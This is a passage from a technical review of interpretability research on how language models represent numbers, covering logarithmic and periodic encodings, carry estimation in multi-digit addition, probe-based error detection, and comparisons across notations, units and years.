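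In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often the integers up to 10,000 appear in four training collections and measured the scaling index in nine models trained on them. Where large numbers were relatively more common, the models compressed them less, as the theory predicts. Models that compressed numbers less also compared them more accurately. But four collections provide only four frequency patterns to compare, and the collections surely differ in other ways, such as how much mathematics they contain. A causal test would train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often each number appears.

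Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much the hidden state for one number varies between the five sentences. In the models, this variation shrank slightly as the numbers grew, whereas the errors people and animals make when estimating quantities grow in proportion to the quantity. The variation at 1,000 was about three quarters of the variation at 1, and along the main direction for size it was only about a quarter in the two instruction-tuned models. Cacioli sees this as evidence that training on text can produce the logarithmic spacing found in biology but not the pattern of errors.

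This comparison depends on whether the axis is even or logarithmic. On an even scale, one would expect errors proportional to the number. On a logarithmic scale, a constant error is already a constant percentage, so the models are closer to the biological pattern than the title suggests. The variation comes from differences between sentences, not random noise. It closely follows the frequency of the numbers (rank correlation about 0.84), perhaps because common numbers occur in more kinds of context.

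How often numbers appear in text may also explain the circles, since frequency is enough to produce the waves that Fu and colleagues studied. The same word counts therefore combine a steady decline as numbers get larger, which could favour a compressed scale, with a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

### A trend and waves in one code

An encoding can place a number on a logarithmic scale and on several circles at the same time. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder built to do both. It adds one term that depends on log₁₀(|x| + 1) to sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. The logarithm gives a number's rough size over a wide range, and the sines and cosines distinguish nearby numbers such as 36 and 37.

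Waves can even provide the linear readout by themselves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words that lie along a scale, such as months or historical years. They prove for simple word embeddings that if the tendency of two such words to occur together depends only on the distance between them, the embeddings consist of waves along the scale, with the slowest waves usually the strongest. A linear probe can recover the position by adding these waves up. For a scale from −1 to 1,

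x = (2/π) · [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

The first wave explains 61 percent of the variation in x, the first five explain 89 percent and the first ten explain 94 percent. A linear probe can therefore score well even if no direction in the hidden state is a number line.

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of such a scale, but their experiments cover time and geography. For numbers, the spacing would depend on what determines which numbers occur together. The waves should run along an even scale if it is the difference between the numbers, and along a logarithmic scale if it is their ratio, so that 10 occurs with 20 as readily as 100 does with 200.

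Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that it uses a code of this kind for the count. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985. But the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of their variation. Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and these ranges get wider as the count rises, much as they would on a compressed scale. Replacing only the part of the hidden state in these six dimensions changed where Claude broke the line.

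Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a straight line would be a poor choice. The model would need either very long vectors or very small gaps to keep 150 positions distinguishable along a line, and a curve through several dimensions avoids both. Their result concerns a count that Claude tracks internally, not numbers in a prompt, so it shows only that a single representation can have curves and uneven resolution and still allow a good linear readout.

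*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that the size and parity of printed numbers are represented along separate directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, these directions were 88.8 degrees apart, so the model can represent both properties without interference. The study used only the numbers from 1 to 9, and the similarity between two numbers' hidden states fitted both their difference and their ratio almost perfectly. Over such a short range, a number and its logarithm have a correlation above 0.95, so the results don't show whether the spacing is even or logarithmic.

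Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared candidate shapes on two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each shape by how well it explained the hidden states at the equals sign, with a penalty for unnecessary flexibility. A "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, came first in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles, came first in 230, often for quantities such as a last digit, and a plain line came first in none. The ribbon was usually best for the numbers being added and for their sum, so both the steady trend and the circle help describe the hidden states.

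The comparisons overlap because the same quantity appears at several layers. But the shapes also affect the model's answers. Replacing the hidden state's values along a shape's directions with their averages lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, while doing the same for all the directions the probes had found lowered it by 12.6 points.

Kumar and colleagues modeled the ribbon with a trend that rises evenly with the number. They didn't test a logarithmic trend, and they used numbers only up to 99. Deciding between the two trends would require fitting both models, with the circles included in each, to numbers with varied last digits over several orders of magnitude, which none of these studies has done.

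## Carrying in sums of several long numbers

A model that writes a sum from left to right needs each carry before writing the digits that produce it. The carry depends on what the remaining digits add up to, so even a model that stores every digit separately has to estimate a size. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models estimate this size as a continuous quantity and then round it down. By this account, most wrong digits come from estimates that fall on the wrong side of a whole number. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, but it is less clear that the model stores the quantity in its hidden states and uses it.

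Wen and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference. They tested Qwen3-4B, an open 36-layer model that uses one token per digit, on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They cut off each answer at its first wrong digit, so the digits before each error they studied were all correct.

### The carry as a quantity

The raw sum of a column is the total of its digits before any carry is added. In 123 + 392 + 136, the raw sums are 5, 14 and 11. Adding the carry from the column on the right to the raw sum, then keeping the last digit, gives the answer's digit for that column.

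The carry potential of a column is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds column in the example, Φ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part of this, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the answer is 651.

Removing the hundreds from the three numbers leaves 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The carry potential is therefore itself a sum, but the model needs only a rough estimate of it. Any estimate that is at least 1 but less than 2 gives the right carry here. In 36 + 59, the carry potential of the tens column is 1.5, which is halfway between 1 and 2 and so leaves the most room for error in either direction.

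### Rounding down a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues assume that the model estimates Φ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and then takes the whole-number part of that estimate.

If σ is 0.1 and Φ is 1.95, an error of more than 0.05 pushes the estimate past 2 and produces a carry of 2 instead of 1. That is half a standard deviation, so it happens about 31 percent of the time. If Φ is 1.5, the error has to exceed five standard deviations in one direction or the other, which happens less than once in a million sums. In general, the chance of a wrong carry is

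Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that an error exceeds z standard deviations in a given direction. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second those that are too large.

One error that Wen and colleagues report is in a sum of three 12-digit numbers, 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401. The answer is 1315288899060. The model wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The digits to the right of that column, 672825, 089834 and 136401, add up to 899,060. The potential is 0.899, so there should be no carry, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

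Across the dataset, errors are most common where the potential is close to 1 or 2 and rarest halfway between whole numbers. The formula fits the measured rate of off-by-one errors with an R² of 0.80 and a σ of about 0.05. For a potential of 1.5, this σ is an error of about 3 percent, roughly the precision of knowing between one and two leading digits of a number.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 4B, with a σ of 0.07, and in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers, with a σ of 0.05. Adding more numbers made Qwen3-4B's estimates much noisier. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. With five numbers, even a potential of 1.5 should lead to a wrong carry about 5 percent of the time.

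The fit describes where errors occur better than how many there are. For random numbers, a σ of 0.05 implies a wrong carry in about 4 percent of columns. If columns fail independently, about 67 percent of answers to sums of 10-digit numbers should be correct, but Qwen3-4B got 28 percent right. For Gemma 3 4B, the same calculation gives 56 percent, against a measured 32 percent. The two figures are close only for Qwen3-8B, at 61 percent predicted and 56 percent measured. Wen and colleagues found that the first and last columns don't follow the usual pattern, which may explain some of the gap.

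The model of errors also doesn't extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) applied it to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B and got an R² of −1.74, worse than assuming a constant error rate. Carry potentials are larger in multiplication, up to 17 for 99 × 99, and Qwen has to add several partial products. When Qwen got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for guessing. A language model with a reliable circle of period 2 and a less reliable one of period 5 would make such errors, but Llama 3.2 3B and a small Gemma model showed no such pattern.

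### Looking one column ahead

The lookahead rule that Baeumel and colleagues propose needs no continuous quantity. Under this rule, the model checks only the next column and guesses the carry when that column doesn't determine it. With two numbers, this happens only when the column's digits add up to 9.

They calculate that a model using this rule would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4 percent of the time. Gemma 7B scored 97.1 percent and Mistral 7B 94.6 percent. With a solved example in the prompt, they scored 98.0 and 97.5 percent. The calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 in 10 percent of cases, so guessing half of those correctly would give 95 percent. Three of the four measured scores are higher, which suggests that the models often do better than guessing.

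The rule explains why long lists of numbers are hard to add. Adding more numbers allows larger incoming carries, so more column sums leave the outgoing carry uncertain. The share of ambiguous columns rises by 10 percentage points with each additional number, up to ten numbers, and is 30 percent for four.

Looking one column ahead uses only the first term of the carry potential. In 147 + 255, that term is 0.9, and the units add 0.12, for a total of 1.02. Both accounts therefore predict errors when the potential is near a whole number, but they differ when the next column adds up to 9. A model that looks one column ahead and then guesses would be wrong half the time, whatever the later digits are. A model that makes a noisy estimate of the whole potential, with a σ of 0.05, would be wrong about 4 percent of the time at 0.91 and 42 percent at 0.99. The narrow peaks in Wen and colleagues' error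 curve fit the noisy estimate better, but the two groups tested different models and nobody has compared the accounts on the same sums.

### Maps of the hidden states

Plotting the error curve requires only the numbers in each problem and the model's answers. Wen and colleagues' claims about how the model represents carries, however, started from two-dimensional maps of its hidden states. They made these maps with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when it flattens a space with many dimensions.

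The maps show the final-layer states just before the model writes the fifth digit of the answer. The states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, and each cluster splits into groups by the size of the carry. States with the same raw sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For a raw sum of 1, the path goes from the cluster for 1 (no carry) to those for 2 (a carry of 1) and 3 (a carry of 2). Most states that lead to wrong answers lie between clusters.

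Such maps can distort distances and create gaps that aren't in the data. A plot of the two main PCA directions, which account for only 18 percent of the variation, shows the digit clusters but not the threads. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space. Along most threads, a state's distance from the average state for a given digit and carry changed steadily with the carry potential, so the ordering is not just a product of the map.

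This arrangement of the final hidden states could still reflect uncertainty about the output rather than a stored quantity. The final hidden state determines the score of every digit, so when 4 and 5 score almost equally, that state must lie near the boundary between them. Any method of adding that becomes less certain near a carry threshold would produce this arrangement.

Earlier layers are more informative. In Qwen3-4B, a small neural probe for the carry potential becomes much more accurate at layer 24, while applying the model's output vectors directly to the hidden states doesn't reveal the digit until about layer 30. The probe can therefore read something related to the potential before the model has put its answer into output form.

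### Reading carries and changing them

Wen and colleagues also fitted probes to the final-layer states at the fifth digit. They used logistic regression for everything except the carry potential, which they predicted with a regression and then rounded down:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8 percent |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.6 percent |
| Carry | 96.8 percent |
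| Correct digit | 94.9 percent |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1 percent |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4 percent |

Rounding discards the fractional part of the potential, which is what distinguishes it from an ordinary carry. The probe's score of 92.1 percent means that it usually finds the right whole number, but the score doesn't measure whether it can distinguish 1.2 from 1.8. The probe that predicts the carry directly scores higher, so these results alone give no reason to prefer a continuous quantity to three separate labels for carries of 0, 1 and 2.

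Wen and colleagues tested whether the direction matters for the answer by pushing final-layer states along the line from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 2". In the four examples they show, the two with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00 switched digits after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while those with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36 needed about 0.5. The noisy estimate predicts this order. But a push in the last layer acts almost directly on the scores of the digits, so the test gives little evidence about how earlier layers work out the carry.

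Changing a carry before the model has used it is much harder. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it wrote out additions step by step. Linear probes could read the carries, but shifting the model's activations along the probes' directions didn't change them correctly. Dalton then chose pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, so that swapping the carry should change a single digit of the answer.

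A method that learns which part of a hidden state to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of 64 pairs, but in only 1.6 percent for a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. Activation patching at eight tokens before the relevant step never produced the predicted answer. Dalton points out that the interventions may have missed the right place, or that the model may spread the carry over many places. In either case, a probe can read carries far more easily than a researcher can set them, as with the number direction.

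### The correct digit behind a wrong answer

If a wrong carry comes from a small error in an estimate, the model should still contain much of the information about the correct answer. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that probes can recover the correct first digit of a sum from Gemma 2 2B even when the model writes a wrong one. The model got about half of their 800 problems wrong, so a probe that copied its answer would have scored about 50 percent. All the probes except the linear one scored over 90 percent.

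Sun and colleagues turned these probes into error detectors. In the simplest version, one probe reads the digit the model is about to write, another reads the correct digit, and the detector flags an error when they disagree. Another version is a single small network trained to predict whether the answer is right. Most of the detectors were over 90 percent accurate, and some came close to 95 percent. Without further training, they were about 85 percent accurate on the steps of addition-only word problems, so they don't depend entirely on the form of the prompt.

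Detecting an error was easier than getting the model to fix it. In the word problems, the best detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but asking the model to redo them fixed at most 21 of them (11.8 percent). Sun and colleagues doubt that the hidden states contain a clean copy of the correct answer. They think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode.

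The results from Qwen3-4B support this caution. Most of Qwen's digits are correct, so a probe for the correct digit can score well by reading what the model is about to write. Its 94.9 percent accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' similar result. When Wen and colleagues used a neural probe for the correct digit to override the model's output, it fixed only 32 percent of the wrong digits. Sun and colleagues' training set had as many wrong answers as right ones, so predicting the model's own answer would have worked less well for their probes.

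Wen and colleagues' own correction method uses one probe for the last digit of the raw sum and another for the carry potential. It accepts the model's digit if some carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential would explain it, and otherwise calculates a new digit from the two probes. If the probes give a raw sum ending in 5 and a potential of 1.95, for example, it accepts both 6 and 7. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

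| Method | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3 percent | 28.1 percent |
| Probe for the correct digit | 89.1 percent | 30.0 percent |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.3 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Two probes, tolerance of 0.1 | 89.6 percent | 32.4 percent |

Without the tolerance, the method fixes more wrong digits but also makes many correct ones wrong when their potential is close to a whole number. In a separate test without tolerance, supplying the true carry raised digit accuracy to 96.0 percent, while supplying the true raw sum raised it to only 90.5 percent, which suggests that the carry is harder to recover.

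The correction shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model uses it, because the method overwrites the answer from outside. Wen and colleagues nevertheless call it a causal validation of their account. At the fifth digit, 93 percent of the model's errors were off by one, which is the kind of error a slightly wrong carry produces. The method was designed to fix these errors, but it fixed 15 percent of them and 25 percent of the others.

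### The order in which signals appear

*Addition in Four Movements* traces when different kinds of information become readable in Llama 3 8B. It fits logistic probes to the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 147 + 255 =" at each of the 32 layers:

1. The form of the problem, such as whether the larger number comes first, is almost perfectly readable by layer 14, even for four-digit numbers.
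2. Carries become easier to read from about layer 14 and are almost perfectly readable by layer 19.
3. The sum becomes readable at about the same time, with a sharp rise around layer 16.
4. The separate digits of the sum reach high accuracy only after about layer 28.
5. The correct answer first becomes the top-scoring token between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

The probes for the sum and for its digits had different tasks, so their results don't show that the model finds the sum first and splits it into digits later. The sum probes had to distinguish ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. That digit must therefore be readable by layer 19 when the others are fixed. The digit probes had to work for sums with any combination of digits. In Yan's steering experiments on Llama 3 8B, the direction for a digit changed with the digits before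 it, which would make this task harder for a linear probe.

The carries and the sum become readable together, so the order also doesn't show that the model calculates the carries first and uses them to find the sum. Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to determine every carry before it writes anything. Qwen3-4B determines one digit at a time, but its raw sum, correct digit and carry potential also all become much more readable at the same layer, 24. Both studies use probes to measure this timing, and *Addition in Four Movements* acknowledges that probes can't establish which signals the model depends on.

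### Carry errors in larger models

Larger models also make carry errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial and open models 10,000 problems adding two numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. All six models' accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better because it usually used a program to do the addition.

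Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. In a "close carry" error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, including its own carry. With two numbers, those are the columns where the carry potential is between 0.9 and 1.1, so noise in the estimate would cause errors in the same places.

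| Model | Errors explained by the two kinds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 percent |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 percent |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 percent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 percent |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came from close carries, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers contained only a close carry error and 8,081 only a misalignment. Tokenization seems to contribute to the misalignments. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

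Bie and colleagues also tested whether close carry errors are independent of one another. If they are, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p should get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has around 15. At an error rate of 2 percent for each, about 74 percent of such sums would be right. Assuming independence, they predicted fairly well how many close carries a model would get right before its first mistake, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry. Fresh noise in each column would produce independent errors, but other causes could too.

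More recent tests don't count carry errors separately. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 number tasks, only some of which are additions. On longer numbers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 76.6 to 40.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 82.2 to 50.0 percent. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 63.4 percent with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4 to 85.0 percent when it could reason at length, which took 21 times as many tokens. Reasoning in steps lets a model calculate a carry and write it down instead of estimating it in advance.

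Newer models have done better on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal multiplication test by sanand0 (2025). In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly, including the nine-digit problem that no model had solved in May 2025. Long multiplication involves adding many partial products, so these models can evidently handle long chains of carries, at least when they can write out intermediate steps. The test doesn't show whether they have become better at estimating a carry in a single pass, as Qwen3-4B had to do.

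## Numbers outside addition: comparison, scientific text and dates

A rough idea of two numbers' sizes is often enough to tell which is larger, though not to add them exactly, so if language models use a number direction for anything, they are likely to use it for comparison. Yuchi and colleagues found that linear probes on seven open models could identify the larger of two numbers more than 90 percent of the time, while the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Other researchers have found directions for birth years and latitudes, which a model has to recall because they aren't in the prompt.

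### One probe for two notations

Yuchi and colleagues built 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and wrote one number of each pair in scientific notation. A typical question is "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They used 8,000 pairs to fit their probes and 1,600 to test them. Their magnitude probes work like those of Zhu and colleagues.

In the best layer of Mistral 7B, a probe fitted on both ordinary and scientific notation had a median error of about 2.3 percent. Probes fitted on one notation did badly on the other. R² fell to 0.56 when a probe for ordinary notation was applied to scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the other direction. The low error of the joint probe therefore does not by itself show that the model places 570 and 5.7 × 10² at the same point on a common scale.

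A probe can work for both notations without a shared scale. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for the logarithm of a number in ordinary notation and a second for the logarithm of a number in scientific notation, and the unused entry is always 0. A probe that adds the two entries would give the exact logarithm in either notation. A probe fitted only on ordinary numbers could ignore the second entry, and it would then predict the same value for every number in scientific notation. The measured scores fall between this case and a fully shared scale.

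Scientific notation also gives probes a shortcut, because the last token of 5.7 × 10² is the exponent, which gives the number's length. If the numbers are random within each length, the exponent alone is enough for an R² of about 0.988. A probe fitted on such numbers may therefore not find a general measure of size, even if the hidden states contain one. Yuchi and colleagues similarly call the single-notation probes underdetermined, meaning that many different directions fit the training data about equally well.

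### Numbers in scientific papers

The researchers also ran whole scientific papers through the models and fitted probes to 5,000 of the numbers in them. For Mistral 7B, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19 percent.

With a median error of 19 percent and an R² of 0.51, the probe is probably moderately accurate for many numbers and far off for some. A 19 percent error is about 0.25 in the base-2 logarithm. If the errors followed a bell curve with that median, an R² of 0.51 would mean that most of the numbers in the papers lay within a factor of 1.5 of their average, which is implausible for a collection that includes scientific notation.

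Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, and that a model may represent these in different parts of the hidden state. Their search pattern matches anything written with a decimal point, so it would include section numbers such as 3.1, which a model would probably not represent as quantities. A shortage of data may also contribute, since they fitted the probe on 4,000 numbers, slightly fewer than its 4,096 weights.

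Yuchi and colleagues say their probes reach the 2.3 percent error only by overfitting to very specific prompts. Štefánik and colleagues' sinusoidal probes had a similar problem when fitted on arithmetic.

### When two numbers are close

The base-2 logarithms of 570 and 580 are 9.155 and 9.180, a difference of 0.025. A median error of 2.3 percent is 0.033 on the same scale, so the probe's typical error is larger than the difference between the two numbers. If the errors for the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the predictions would be in the right order about 64 percent of the time.

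The probes did worse than this calculation predicts. For pairs within about 15 percent of each other, they should have been right well over 80 percent of the time, but they did no better than guessing. The median error is probably misleading here, because it comes from the best layer of one model and doesn't reflect the largest errors. Even with an R² of 0.998, the root mean squared error could be about 0.34, ten times the median.

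The hidden state at the end of the question is a better predictor of which number is larger. Yuchi and colleagues fitted a logistic classifier to it, and in the higher layers its accuracy was above 95 percent for most models. The classifiers also did worse when the two numbers were close, but for four of the seven models they did much better than comparing separate predictions of each number's magnitude.

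A linear classifier can succeed even if the model hasn't compared the numbers. If the final hidden state holds log a along one direction and log b along another, the classifier can make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by fitting another probe at the same token to predict log₂(a/b), the difference between the two logarithms. In three models, this probe did about as well as the classifier on close pairs, so subtraction could explain those results. In the other four, the classifier was clearly better, and the researchers infer that these models had already made the comparison.

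### Why the answers are worse than the probes

To test the models' own answers, the researchers gave each one a single solved example before the question. The table compares these answers with the classifier's accuracy and with the results of two kinds of further training:

| Model | Answers, one example | Answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added probe loss | Classifier on original model |
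|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 percent | 86.7 percent | 89.7 percent | 95.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 percent | 84.1 percent | 95.2 percent | 97.4 percent |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 percent | 94.4 percent | 94.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 percent | 96.4 percent | 95.8 percent | 94.8 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 percent | 95.7 percent | 99.3 percent | 96.4 percent |
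| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 percent | 87.8 percent | 90.3 percent | 93.5 percent |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 percent | 96.2 percent | 99.0 percent | 98.9 percent |
| Average | 57.3 percent | 91.6 percent | 94.8 percent | 96.4 percent |

The classifier is much more accurate than the models' own answers, but it had the advantage of training on 8,000 labelled pairs. Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs closes most of the gap, so the original models may have contained the relevant information without having learned to use it for this unusual task.

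Some of the wrong answers also had little to do with numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number, regardless of the values. When the researchers swapped the order of the numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer. Accuracy rose for every model with five examples whose correct answers alternated between the two positions, but the small models were still close to chance on pairs within about 7 percent of each other.

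Yuchi and colleagues report that the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 percent accuracy, although Levy and Geva had found some errors in such comparisons. High accuracy here isn't evidence of a number line, because a model can compare two whole numbers in ordinary notation by checking their lengths and then their digits from left to right. This method doesn't work when the notations differ, so mixed comparisons are a better test of whether a model can use a number's size.

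GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94.2 percent with one example, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 92.1 percent. On the closest pairs, both were right 75 to 85 percent of the time even with several examples. The researchers had no access to the models' hidden states, so these scores don't show how either model made the comparison.

### Training the comparison into the hidden states

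For the "added probe loss" in the table, Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and the classifier together. The quantity to minimise was

L = L(answer) + 0.02 · L(classifier)

where L(answer) penalises wrong answers and L(classifier) penalises hidden states from which the classifier can't tell which number is larger. They attached the classifier 90 percent of the way through the network. Average accuracy rose from 91.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8 percent. The gain was 11 points for one of the DeepSeek models and almost nothing for Llama 2, while Llama 3.1 became slightly worse.

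Yuchi and colleagues conclude that improving a model's internal representation also improves its answers, but the gain they found comes from training the comparison itself, so it doesn't support the idea that a better number direction leads to better answers. The classifier loss shapes the hidden states, but it also gives the model the correct answer a second time, at an earlier layer. Any extra training signal might help, so a fairer test would add a loss for some other property of the numbers. They tried one for the logarithm of each number, and it didn't improve the answers. They think the probes were already too accurate on these prompts for it to make a difference.

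They name several other limits. They used one prompt template and the same solved examples throughout, included no negative exponents such as 10⁻³, and left out units. They also never changed a hidden state to see whether the answer would change.

### A comparison that uses number directions

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and replaced the hidden state's value along a single direction, leaving the rest unchanged. They found some of the directions with PCA and others with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping values along it changes the answer as intended.

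Their account has four steps:

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at each number encodes its size along one direction, even though the hidden states as a whole lie on a curve.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where it gets its own, nearly perpendicular direction.
3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes within limited ranges.
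4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into one signal for which number is larger.

After the second step, the hidden state contains

x = f₁(y₁) · v₁ + f₂(y₂) · v₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ describe how position depends on size. This works like a map with one number on each axis, and a straight line can separate the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. The spacing hardly matters. Comparison only requires positions that preserve the order of the numbers, so even and logarithmic spacing would both work. Twelve neurons do much of the comparing, six in each layer. When the researchers held these neurons at their original activity, patches to the two directions became much less effective.

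Patching also showed that the comparison is separate from producing the digits of the answer. When the researchers patched the state from "60 and 10" into "3 and 10", Qwen tended to answer 3. The patch had changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, and the model then copied the number at that position. A rough size can be enough for the comparison, because the copying step supplies the exact digits.

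This is stronger evidence that a model uses a number direction than any of the steering experiments on sums, but the task is narrow. The two numbers always had different first digits, so a direction that encoded only the tens digit would have been enough. The results don't show whether Qwen compares 61 and 68 in the same way. Hindupur and colleagues also point out that distributed alignment search can find shortcuts, and that their patches show which directions can change the answer but don't prove that the model needs them.

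With three numbers, the model seems to mark at each number whether it is the largest so far. The patches rarely changed the answer in this case, so the researchers measured shifts in the scores of the possible answers instead.

### Lengths and weights

Units make comparison harder because the larger number can describe the smaller quantity, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, argue that models combine two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, rather than converting both quantities to a common scale, such as 1.1 m and 1.2 m. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

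They tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. To see what the answers depended on, they used simple regressions to predict how strongly each model preferred one quantity to the other. For metric lengths in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the true ratio of the two lengths gave an R² of 0.69, and the two cues gave 0.82. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the ratio gave 0.02 and the cues gave 0.76.

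Interventions supported the same conclusion. Swapping the parts of the hidden state that encode the differences in number and unit changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping the parts that encode each quantity on a common scale. But Sasaki and colleagues swapped 1,024 dimensions in total, two fifths of this model's hidden state. That is far more than a single number direction, so the model could represent the cues in many other ways. Swapping the common-scale parts also worked better than chance, so the model may encode those values too.

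Cacioli found that the hidden states of two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, arranged durations from one second to one year, and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Yet both models did no better than guessing when asked to pick the longer duration or the greater distance. When plain quantities were worded differently, as in "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama could distinguish values that differed by about 20 percent, but Mistral showed no such pattern.

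### Years written in the prompt

A year is a number, but its meaning also depends on the present. A language model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction in OLMo 2 7B, at the last token of the year, controls this choice. At layers 4 to 22, replacing the value along this direction with the value from another year changed the verb's tense as expected.

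The task has only two outcomes, past or not past, so the direction may encode only which side of the present a year falls on, not how far away it is. In early layers, the researchers could also copy in the value from a four-digit number that wasn't a date, which worked more than 90 percent of the time. At that stage, the model seems to treat a year much like any other number. *The Other Mind* (2025) describes a similar progression in ten models. Early layers encode a year's numerical value on a logarithmic scale, while deeper layers encode its distance from a reference year. In Llama models, both encodings remain in the later layers, but in Qwen models, the encoding of numerical value becomes much weaker once the encoding of distance appears.

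### Birth years and other remembered numbers

Unlike "What is the sum of 36 and 59?", the question "In what year was Karl Popper born?" contains no digits, so the model has to retrieve 1902 from what it learned in training, using only the name.

This difference affects what a probe can show. A probe at the token 36 might compute the number's value from unrelated labels for 3 and 6, or rely on the digit count, but a name has no digits to use in either way. If a probe at a name recovers the year, the hidden state must contain something ordered in time, though not necessarily a number. The state may encode that someone was a seventeenth-century painter or a twentieth-century footballer, and a probe could estimate the birth year fairly well from such facts. A probe could likewise estimate a city's latitude from its country.

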